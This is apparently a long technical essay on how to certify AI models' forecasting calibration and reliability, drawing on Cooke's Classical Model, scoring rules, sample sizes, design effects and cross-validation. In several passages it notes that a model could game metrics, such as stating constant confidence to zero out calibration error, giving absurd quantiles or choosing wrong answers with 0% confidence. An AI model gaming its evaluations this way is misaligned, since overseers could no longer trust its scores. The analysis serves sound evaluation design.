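C is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives the same three figures for every question. Those figures were right as often as they should be because the true percentages in this test happened to be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Someone who saw only the calibration scores would choose C.

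The product can still hide a weakness that is milder than B's. A model with a calibration score of 0.10 and an information score of 3.2 has a product of 0.32, the same as A's. This hardly matters for weighting experts, but a certificate should set a separate minimum for each score.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, α. Cooke lets the analyst set α where the combined forecast scores best, at a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or low enough to include everyone. A certifier can't use the first method, because it depends on the other members of the panel, or the third, because it would exclude nobody. The certifier therefore has to fix a threshold in advance, and a threshold of 0.05 would exclude B.

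### When the range depends on the panel

The three models' information scores used a fixed range from 0 to 100. Many quantities have no such limits, so their range depends on who else is on the panel. Hanea and Nane call the information score "group dependent" for this reason, and Cooke warns that scores from different studies are not strictly comparable.

Suppose a planner asks how many extra beds a hospital will need, A again gives 20, 40 and 70, and the true figure is 45. If A is the only model on the panel, L is 20 and U is 70, so the range runs from 15 to 75 and A's information score is 0.04. If a second model joins the panel and gives 30, 80 and 220, the range becomes 0 to 240 and A's score rises to 1.18, although its answer hasn't changed.

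| Range for the question | A's information score for 20, 40, 70 |
|---|---|
| 15 to 75 (A alone) | 0.04 |
| 0 to 100 (fixed in advance) | 0.39 |
| 0 to 240 (with a vaguer model) | 1.18 |

This does little harm on a human panel, where everyone's score uses the same range and only the comparison matters. On a certificate, it would make the score almost meaningless, because a developer could raise a model's score by adding a very vague model to the panel.

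The true answer can also stretch the range. If A were alone on the panel and the hospital needed 220 extra beds, the range would again be 0 to 240 and the information score 1.18, so A would look more informative because of a bad miss.

The certifier can solve both problems by fixing the range for every question before the test. For hospital beds, the range could run from zero to twice the highest figure in the past ten years. The certifier also needs a rule for answers outside the range, such as counting them as misses and leaving the range unchanged. Information is always measured relative to a background distribution, which doesn't have to be flat. Using the distribution of past figures might be even better, because the score would then show how much the model narrows down the answer compared with someone who has only those figures.

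### Does the score encourage honest answers?

Statisticians usually want a scoring rule to be proper. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. The unsquared gap is not proper. Its expected value is 0.42 if she says 70% but 0.30 if she says 100%, so she can improve her expected score by exaggerating.

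In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asks whether Cooke's weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly for each variable. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) notes critics' objection that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

Cooke replies that the whole weight, including the cut-off, is strictly proper in the long run, for average probabilities. Cooke and Goossens explain this with a thought experiment. An expert has given quantiles for many questions and then learns how the analyst will score them. If the expert could now change the percentages attached to the quantiles, choosing the ones the expert really believes would give the highest expected weight.

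The argument depends on the cut-off. With enough questions, an expert whose percentages are wrong on average will almost certainly fall below any fixed cut-off and get no weight, while an honest expert will usually stay above it. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) acknowledges that the theory requires a positive cut-off but doesn't determine its value. The theory also doesn't specify how many questions count as the long run.

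Cooke also thinks that proper scores for single questions measure the wrong thing. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. The Brier score is 0.25 for every toss, whether it lands heads or tails, so the total is the same for 50 heads as for 100. A hundred heads would be overwhelming evidence that the forecaster was wrong about the coin, and a test of the whole set would show this where the total score doesn't.

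Cooke's reply works for experts who answer each question sincerely. It doesn't answer Clemen's question about each variable, because honesty on average is compatible with absurd individual answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about 20 percentages except that all of them lie between 1 and 99. It could answer like this:

| Number of questions | Stated quantiles | Bin containing the true answer |
|---|---|---|
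| 1 | 99.7, 99.8, 99.9 | First |
| 9 | 0.1, 99.8, 99.9 | Second |
| 9 | 0.1, 0.2, 99.9 | Third |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Fourth |

The counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, so the calibration score is 1. The information score is 3.06, because each answer puts a lot of probability on a tiny part of the range. The product is 3.06, almost ten times A's, and the cut-off doesn't prevent this.

A human expert would have trouble explaining such figures in an interview. A model trained to maximize the score might produce similar figures without its developer intending it. The certifier should therefore keep the scoring formula out of the model's training as far as possible, and check the answers one at a time.

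The interval score is a suitable check. For a 90% interval, it is the interval's width plus, if the true answer falls outside, 20 times the distance from the answer to the nearest end of the interval. Lower scores are better. If the true answers to the first and last questions in the table were both 50, the model's average score would be about 189. A's intervals are typically 50 points wide, and three of its 20 missed the true answer. If each of those missed by five points, A's average would be 65.

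The interval score can reward absurd claims if forecasters choose their own confidence level, as Nane and Cooke (2024) show in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An honest 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95. A forecaster who claims a 40% chance that the truth is exactly 0.5 has an expected score of 0.83, which is better because lower scores are better. The certifier can prevent this by requiring 90% intervals from everyone. The score also depends on the units, a problem that Cooke's counts avoid.

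Another common score for numerical forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole stated distribution with the true answer. It depends on the units too, and it can hide overconfidence. With the truth again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Nane and Cooke compare a forecaster who spreads probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 with one who spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Both have an expected score of about 0.197, although the first treats 30% of the true answers as impossible and the second treats 60% as impossible.

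### Scores for right-or-wrong answers

Many questions for AI models have no numerical answer, so quantiles can't be used to score them. Cooke's book includes a version of the method for events that either happen or don't. Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used this version and that it needs many more seed questions than the quantile version. They also say that analysts shouldn't mix the two kinds of question in one score. AI researchers mostly use the Brier score, the log score or expected calibration error instead.

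The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A probability of 90% scores −0.11 and one of 10% scores −2.30, so scores closer to zero are better. Expected calibration error groups the answers by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each group *b*, it compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

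ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the group and N is the total.

Nane and Cooke use two imaginary weather forecasters to show how such scores can disagree. Each forecasts the chance of rain on 1,000 days, giving 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on five of the days given 5%, 15 of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it rains on one day in each group with a forecast below 50% and on 99 days in each group with a forecast above 50%.

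| Score | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Log score (closer to zero is better) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.24 |

Nane and Cooke double the squared gap, which gives the two forecasters Brier scores of 0.34 and 0.18. The second forecaster does better on both proper scores despite being badly calibrated. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) describe the classic explanation that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part is small when the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Without the doubling, the first forecaster's score is 0 + 0.168, and the second's is 0.078 + 0.010.

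Whether the second forecaster is a poor basis for decisions depends on the decision, though Cooke pities anyone who relies on that forecaster. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be wrong on 1% of days with the second forecaster and 25% with the first. But a concert organizer who cancels whenever the forecast is above 10% would cancel on all 400 days when the second forecaster gives a chance between 15% and 45%, and it would rain on only four of them. An engineer could easily correct the second forecaster's fault by changing every low forecast to 1% and every high one to 99%, which would lower the Brier score to 0.01. A certifier should reject the second forecaster's raw output, but might well prefer the corrected output to the first forecaster's.

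### What expected calibration error leaves out

Expected calibration error is the easiest of these scores to explain and to manipulate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can bring it close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% as its confidence would have no calibration error, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports calibration error together with the Brier score and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always gives 70% would have an AUROC of 50%, the same as chance, because ties count as half.

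*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that this measure can also give a miscalibrated forecaster a lower expected error than an honest one. Suppose two independent events have a 40% and a 60% chance of happening. An honest forecaster states those figures, which fall in different groups, so each group contains one event and the expected error is 0.48. If the forecaster says 50% for both, the events fall in the same group and their errors can cancel out, so the expected error drops to 0.24. The honest forecaster does have the better expected Brier score, at 0.24 against 0.25 (lower is better). The incentive to misreport is much weaker with hundreds of answers in each group, but many tests have fewer.

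Another problem arises if the model learns the outcomes during the test. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, who found a way to produce forecasts that will be calibrated in the long run whatever happens, using only the earlier outcomes and no knowledge of the subject. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes how a strategic forecaster can use later, predictable events to cancel out earlier errors. It proves that in this setting, no measure that meets the usual basic requirements can make honesty exactly the best policy, although some come close. A certifier can avoid the problem by collecting all the answers before revealing any outcomes.

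### Multiple-choice questions

On multiple-choice questions, the result depends on whether the model gives a probability for one option or for all of them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored only the probability of the chosen letter. They describe the Brier score as proper, which is true once the letter is fixed. But the model also chooses the letter, so it can get a perfect score of zero by choosing a wrong option and giving it 0% confidence.

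Even without cheating, a model can get a misleading score. Suppose it correctly rules out two of the four options but can't choose between the other two. If it picks one with 50% confidence, it scores 0.25 whether or not the answer is right. A model that guesses at random with 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, which is better. So a model that scores worse than random guessing on this test may still have more knowledge than a random guesser.

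Asking for a probability for every option solves both problems. The certifier adds up the squared gaps for all four, using 1 for the right option and 0 for the others:

| What the model states | Brier score, one option | Brier score, all four options | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each option | 0.1875 on average | 0.75 | −1.39 |
| 50% for each of two options, one of them right | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
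| 100% for the right option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the score covers all four options, the model that ruled out two of them does better than the one that knew nothing. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) describes a related problem. Even a calibration measure that encourages honest probabilities for yes-or-no events stops doing so when applied only to a model's stated confidence in its answer. The paper gives a corrected version.

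The same loophole exists for open questions that an examiner marks right or wrong. A model could give the same nonsense answer to every question with 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score. Here the certifier can't ask for a probability for every possible answer, so the certificate also needs a minimum accuracy.

The choice between the Brier and log scores depends mainly on how much small probabilities matter. If a model gives a dangerous outbreak a 1% chance and it happens, its Brier score is 0.98 and its log score is −4.6. If the model had said 0.1%, its Brier score would be almost the same, at 0.998, but its log score would be −6.9. The log score is therefore the better choice for rare but serious events, if the certifier has enough of them to test.

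The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so a model that gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, and no number of good answers can make up for it. Models that state whole percentages will sometimes make this mistake. The certifier can tell the model to stay between, say, 0.5% and 99.5%, and move any figure outside that range to the nearest limit before scoring. For ordinary multiple-choice tests, the Brier score over all the options is simpler and less sensitive to one bad answer.

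## Deciding how many questions a domain needs

Studies of human experts use few seed questions. The 45 published studies that Calleo reanalysed used 7 to 21, with a median of 10. The main reason is that experts tire, but Hanea and Nane base even their newer minimum of 15 on practical experience rather than proper studies of fatigue.

Critics have long doubted that ten questions are enough. Williams and colleagues cite Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten to work well. They also cite Bolger and Rowe, who say that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. A human panel would not answer that many questions, but an AI model easily could. A certifier can therefore decide what the certificate has to show, then work out how many questions that takes.

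### Why ten questions are too few

Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time. The true answers fall in the four bins in shares of exactly 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, when they should be 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With these shares, the test statistic T is 0.0888 times the number of questions, so the calibration score falls as the test gets longer:

| Questions | True answers in each bin | Calibration score | 95% confidence interval for coverage |
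|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 5, 20, 20, 5 | 0.22 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 20, 80, 80, 20 | 0.0005 | 74% to 85% |

The model is equally overconfident in all three tests. On ten questions it still gets the highest score anyone can get, because a perfect match would need half a true answer in each outer bin, which is impossible. With a pass mark of 0.05, the model would pass with 80 questions and fail with 90.

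A certifier therefore can't compare scores from tests of different lengths. Hanea and Nane describe how to adjust for this with human panels by calculating T as if the longer test had only as many questions as the shorter one. The model's result on 200 questions would then score 0.83 again. This is reasonable for comparing experts from different studies, but on a certificate it would discard the evidence from the other 190 questions.

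Very long tests have the opposite problem of penalizing faults that few users would care about. A model whose 90% intervals contain the truth 89% of the time, with the misses split evenly between the two ends, would score below 0.05 after about 7,300 questions. The calibration score measures how strong the evidence is against perfect calibration, and with enough questions the evidence is strong even when the fault is tiny. A certificate should therefore also give a confidence interval for coverage, as in the last column of the table. Those intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the simpler one that Miller uses.

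To choose the number of questions, the certifier first has to decide how large a shortfall in coverage would matter. If *c* is the lowest coverage that the test must be able to tell apart from 90%, and the chance of error in each direction is 5%, the approximate number of independent questions is

n = (1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(c(1 − c))) / (0.9 − c))²

For 80% coverage this gives about 130 questions, and for 85% it gives about 470. Halving the shortfall roughly quadruples the number.

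### Claims about rare failures

A claim that a model rarely fails needs a different calculation. If a model fails on 1% of tasks, its chance of completing 299 tasks in a row without a failure is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A clean run of 299 independent tasks therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the counts for rarer failures, and the same formula gives the others:

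| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks in a row without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the certifier can rule out a failure rate of about three divided by the number of tasks.

Many existing tests are too short for such claims. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, covers dozens of subjects. These have between 91 and 1,534 questions each, with a median of 173, according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026). A perfect score on 173 questions would only support a claim that the error rate is below 1.7%.

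Requiring no failures keeps the test short, but most good models would not pass. A model that fails on 0.5% of tasks, half the 1% limit, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 tasks. The certifier could allow one failure in 473 tasks or two in 628 and have the same confidence in the result. Allowing two would raise this model's chance of passing from 22% to 39%. The certifier has to choose the rule before the test, because a developer who could switch to a longer test after each failure would have several chances to pass.

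For the rarest failures, no practical number of tasks is enough. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that complied with one such request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of refusing all 520. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, a certifier would need 299,572 tasks. Kaur puts the realistic maximum at 100,000 tasks and concludes that claims about failures this rare need another kind of evidence.

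### When questions share a cause

All these counts assume that the questions are independent. Suppose a model forecasts flu admissions in 20 regions for the same winter, and admissions in the regions always rise and fall together. The model's probabilities are correct, so over many winters the true figures exceed its high figures 5% of the time. But in any one winter, all 20 true answers fall in the same bin, so they provide only as much evidence as one answer. The calibration score can then be no higher than 0.0000005, and the model fails every year even though its probabilities are correct.

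Most seeds are less closely related than this. Calleo simulated panels of sound experts whose seeds had a common cause, and counted how often the standard score fell below 0.05. This should happen to about 5% of sound experts. In the simulations with the strongest dependence, it happened much more often:

| Seed questions | Effective number of questions | Sound experts scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
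| 10 | 6 | 14% |
| 30 | 10 | 39% |
| 50 | 11 | 57% |
| 100 | 13 | 68% |

The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would provide the same evidence. Going from 10 seed questions to 100 only doubles the effective number, but the standard formula treats the evidence as ten times as strong. As a result, the longer test rejects many more experts who are sound.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an average. With N independent questions, the variance of the average is the variance of one question divided by N. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, because each question also varies with the other N − 1. Dividing N by this factor gives the effective number of questions. If the questions come in unrelated groups of *m*, with correlation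 ρ within each group, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, it is 3.4, so 1,000 questions provide as much evidence as about 294 independent ones.

Calleo adapts the design effect to Cooke's four bins. Here the correlation is between surprises, meaning how high or low each true answer falls in the expert's distribution. Sorting the answers into bins weakens the correlation, because two true answers can both be a little higher than expected and still land in different bins. For the usual three quantiles, Calleo shows that the design effect is at least

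1 + 0.2714 × (N − 1) × ρ

where ρ is now the smallest correlation between any two questions. As N grows, N divided by this expression gets closer and closer to 1/(0.2714ρ), or 3.684/ρ, and never passes it. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a million questions carry the evidence of no more than about 15. At 0.1 the ceiling is 37, and at 0.05 it is 74. But the ceiling exists only if every pair is related, so the certifier can escape it by adding questions that depend on other causes.

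The effective number also depends on what the certifier wants to estimate. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) considers a cutoff estimated from grouped data, such as a test score that 90% of pupils should fall below. Uncertainty about how many actually fall below it depends on how often members of a group land on the same side of the cutoff. That frequency can change with the cutoff, so a data set has no single effective size. Conformal prediction relies on such a cutoff, so if the calibration questions are related, the coverage of the corrected intervals will probably vary more than the usual formulas suggest.

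### What the correction changes in human studies

Calleo's simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with the effective number. Cooke's software has long let users do this, but nobody had given a statistical reason for choosing one value over another. A more accurate correction finds the score by simulation, with the same dependence built into the simulated answers. When Calleo supplied the true dependence, this version scored between 3.4% and 6.0% of sound experts below 0.05 in every setting. Estimating the dependence from the same answers raised the figure to as much as 12.9%.

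Fewer effective questions also make it harder to catch bad experts. Calleo simulated overconfident experts whose intervals were only 65% as wide as they should have been. With 30 independent seeds, 65% of these experts scored below 0.05. With fairly strong dependence and a correct allowance for it, only 34% did, because no formula can recover the evidence lost to dependence.

To test how sensitive the scores are to dependence, Calleo recalculated them for 453 experts in the 45 studies under several assumed design effects. With no correction, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. With a design effect of 1.5 the share was 61%, and with 2 it was 53%. The weights changed less, because the best-calibrated experts usually still ranked highest. A design effect of 2 moved more than 5% of the weight in 44% of the studies, but it changed the expert with the most weight in only 9%. Because the design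 effects were assumed, these results don't show how much dependence the studies had.

For three studies, Calleo estimated it from the data. Their seeds asked about similar quantities in several regions and periods, such as the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016:

| Study | Seeds | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
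| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

After the correction, all 15 experts on the political violence panel still scored below 0.05. They had all scored below 0.001 before it, and the highest corrected score was 0.047. In the terrorism study, the correction raised one expert's score from 0.015 to 0.079, which would be enough to pass at a 0.05 threshold. But under two other reasonable assumptions about the dependence, the same expert scored 0.043 or 0.017 and would still fail.

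The estimates are this uncertain because each study has only one set of true answers. If nearly all of them are higher than an expert's medians, the expert may be biased, or something unexpected may have raised them all, and the seeds alone aren't enough to tell which. Calleo suggests using past data on the same quantities to measure how closely they usually move together. Recording the region, period and type of quantity for each seed takes little effort and makes the dependence easier to estimate later.

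### Test sets made from templates

Calleo studied only human panels, so applying the idea to AI tests is an inference. The reasoning is the same, though, and AI tests can have far more questions that are closely related. Developers often produce large tests by filling a few templates with different names and numbers. A model that misinterprets a template may get every version of it wrong. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set with 17,942 rows that came from nine sentences. Its developers count sentences instead of rows when they decide whether part of the test is large enough.

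In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules that engineers had written. A typical question gives a sensor reading and asks which repair to consider. They estimate that the correlation between questions from the same rule is about 0.9, which would make the test equivalent to about 130 independent questions. That figure is probably too low, because when they calculated confidence intervals from the rules instead of the questions, the intervals became 3.2 times as wide, which implies about 500 independent questions, still far fewer than 5,180. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by about two percentage points, but their rule-level intervals overlapped by about three quarters of their width.

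Related questions make the calibration score too harsh on sound models, but they can also let a bad model pass. Suppose a model fails on every version of 5% of templates and succeeds on all the rest. A certifier tests 30 versions of each of ten templates, and the model completes all 300 tasks. If the tasks were independent, this would rule out a failure rate of 1%. But the model had a 0.95^10, or 60%, chance of passing all 300, because the test gave it only ten independent chances to fail.

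Repeated attempts at the same question raise the same issue. Kaur gives the example of a test from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The test used 328 harmful prompts and collected five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a refusal, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.3% and 3.1%. The share of harmful responses would better describe what users receive, but the report didn't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. When a human tester tries a hundred prompts in a row and adapts each one to the previous response, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial.

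### More sources or better error bars

The most effective remedy is to use more sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the benefit with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates. Qiu had a small maths model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from different numbers of templates. The true score was the model's result on the full set. The last column uses clustered error bars, which treat each template as the unit instead of each problem:

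| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score | Clustered 95% intervals that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, a difference of ten points between two models could easily be due to chance. Adding problems from the same templates hardly helps. Going from five per template to ten doubles the length of the test but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

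Sources don't always matter this much. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, but in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects provided only about as much evidence as 26 drawn at random from the whole set. A changing mix of subjects or difficulty may also look like the effect of a shared source. On another maths benchmark, Qiu found that holding the mix constant made ordinary intervals reliable again, so a certifier who already samples within strata has removed part of the problem.

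Clustered error bars, which Miller also recommends, require nothing extra. They work well with many sources but badly with few, because a handful of templates gives little information about how much templates differ. In the extreme case, where Qiu took all 40 programming tasks from one project, the clustered intervals never contained the true score.

Qiu instead estimates the correlation from other data and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten problems each, the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. The wider intervals contained the true score 93% of the time. The other data can come from a pilot with at least 15 sources or from earlier models' results on the same test. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the spread of scores for a typical new one. But the correlation differed between systems,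 so the certifier should recheck it once the new model's results are in.

These methods apply to average scores. For clean runs, Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the usual exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model is safer because it lets the failure rate vary between groups.

### Borrowing from related subdomains

When a subdomain has few questions and no more are available, the certifier can also use results from neighbouring subdomains, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do with partial pooling. An earlier paper, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024), combines a model's average on each topic with a prediction based on its results on other topics, and gives the prediction more weight when the topic has few questions.

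In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task, using about 27 graded answers for each. They checked the estimates against phi-4's results on all 9,324 questions. Simple averages had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pooling the task types barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used how difficult each question was for earlier models and how the benchmarks grouped the task types. Doubling the number of graded answers would have reduced the error by about as much.

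Kawano and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time, but this is an average over all 34 task types. They note that the method's assumptions matter most in the smallest domains, where estimates borrow the most from other domains and there is the least data for detecting a mistake. Borrowing is therefore a good way to improve a table of estimates, but a risky basis for certifying one small subdomain. It is especially unsuitable for claims about rare failures, because an error-free record on common diseases is weak evidence about performance on rare ones.

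### The planners' 400 questions

The certifier for the regional health planners decided on 400 test questions. If the questions were independent and coverage were 90%, the margin of error would be ±2.9 percentage points. But many of the answers depend on the same flu season. If this gives the misses on any two questions a correlation of just 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.01, or about 5, so the 400 questions provide about as much evidence as 80 independent ones.

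| Test | Effective number of questions | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 400 independent questions | 400 | ±2.9 |
| 400 questions from one season | 80 | ±6.6 |
| 800 questions from one season | 89 | ±6.2 |
| 100 questions from each of four seasons | 201 | ±4.1 |

The last row assumes that the seasons are unrelated. Doubling the questions within one season adds almost no evidence, while spreading the original 400 over four seasons more than doubles it. The planners can't wait four years for a certificate, but the certifier could use unpublished hospital records from past winters. However, a model's training data may reveal which of those winters were bad, making the questions easier than real forecasts. If the certifier can't find a fair way to include other seasons, the certificate should give the wider margin and name the season tested.

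## Checking that seed scores predict later answers in the same domain

A certifier who has scored a model on 400 seed questions may still not know how well it will answer the questions people ask next year. The Classical Model assumes that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the targets. The most direct test would be to wait for the true answers to the targets and score the experts on them too, but analysts mostly consult experts about quantities that nobody will ever measure. Colson and Cooke report that the targets were later observed in only two of the 45 studies completed by 2006, and in none of the 33 later studies they reviewed.

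In cross-validation, researchers calculate the experts' weights from some of the seed questions, combine the experts' distributions using those weights, and test the combined forecast on the remaining seed questions. They usually compare it with a forecast that gives every expert equal weight.

### Leaving out one question at a time

Early comparisons used the same seeds to set the weights and to test the result, which favours performance weights. In 2008, Clemen asked how performance weights would do on questions not used to set them. Cooke called this the most important issue in Clemen's comment. According to Cooke, Clemen believed performance weights had no significant advantage over equal weights on new questions.

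Clemen's test removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and scored the combined forecast on the removed seed. Lin and Cheng (2009) used the same method in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. Cooke objected that this method is biased against performance weights, because removing a seed raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it.

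Suppose two experts are equally informative and have the same record on ten seed questions, with 2, 4, 3 and 1 true answers in the four bins, so each gets half the weight. The analyst removes a question whose true answer fell below the first expert's low figure but in the second expert's second bin. On the other nine questions, the first expert's calibration score is 0.73 and the second's is 0.27, so the first expert gets 73% of the weight on the removed question, which that expert got wrong.

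Removing more questions at once reduces this problem but leaves fewer seeds for setting the weights. The analyst needs enough of those to tell good experts from bad ones, and enough seeds in the test to tell which combined forecast is better. Cooke tried using half the seeds for each purpose, and Flandoli and colleagues used 70% for the weights. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) wrote a program that tries every possible division. A study with ten seeds has 1,022 of them.

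The results also depend on the software. Cooke (2016) reports in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that only Eggstaff's group had checked its program against the standard software for the Classical Model. Cooke could not reproduce many of the figures in an earlier paper by Lin and Cheng, and found that Flandoli's program chose the weights incorrectly. In a study of the volcano Vesuvius, Flandoli's program gave performance weights a combined score of 0.377, against 0.365 for equal weights. Eggstaff's program gave 0.231 and 0.380, so equal weights scored higher. Cooke has an obvious interest in these disputes, but this correction went against his own method.

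### Performance weights in 49 studies

With Eggstaff's program, performance weights beat equal weights on new questions in 26 of the 33 later studies. They won in all but one of those studies when tested on the same seed questions used to set the weights (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seeds. They used about 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights and tested on the rest. For a study with ten seeds, they did this for all 45 ways of choosing eight and averaged the scores.

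Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would happen less than once in five million times. On average, the combined score was 1.63 times as high with performance weights. The advantage depended mostly on how well calibrated the panel's best expert was. The ratio was 2.1 where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 where it was below.

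The gain came from more informative distributions. The average calibration score on new questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Cooke and colleagues call this a modest penalty, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster should average about 0.5.

The penalty could be serious for a certificate. Under the standard formula, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.56 on average on tests of two questions. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contained the truth only about 75% of the time, with the misses split evenly above and below, would score about 0.43 on average. This doesn't prove that coverage was 75%, because some of the tests had more than two questions and other faults can lower the score. But it shows that a method can beat its rival in most studies while its intervals are much too narrow.

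The experts' weights were sometimes unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 seeds for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 cases, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three seeds the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any particular set of weights. Because a certificate applies to one particular model, it requires evidence about that model.

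### Testing whether the differences are luck

Some critics suspect that experts' scores differ mainly by chance, perhaps because one expert was tired or another was lucky with the choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts in a panel, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real experts' answers. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If the real experts differed only by luck, their panel should look like a typical shuffled one.

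Luck usually didn't explain the differences between experts' scores. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel had a higher average calibration score than 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce about two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

Shuffling reproduced the lowest scores in the real panels less easily than the highest. This suggests that a very bad score is more likely to reflect a lasting fault than a very good score is to reflect lasting skill. If the same is true of AI models, a certifier can be more confident about refusing a certificate than about issuing one.

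Something that affects an expert only while answering the seeds could produce real differences that don't extend to the targets. The shuffling test can't rule this out, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for cross-validation. A fixed version of a model should behave the same way next month, so the greater risk is that the seeds are unusual, for instance because the model saw some of them in training.

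People often judge experts by reputation instead of seed scores, but the evidence for doing so is weaker. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched their years of experience and publications but not their performance. Weights based on scientific citations also produced badly calibrated forecasts.

### Better single estimates

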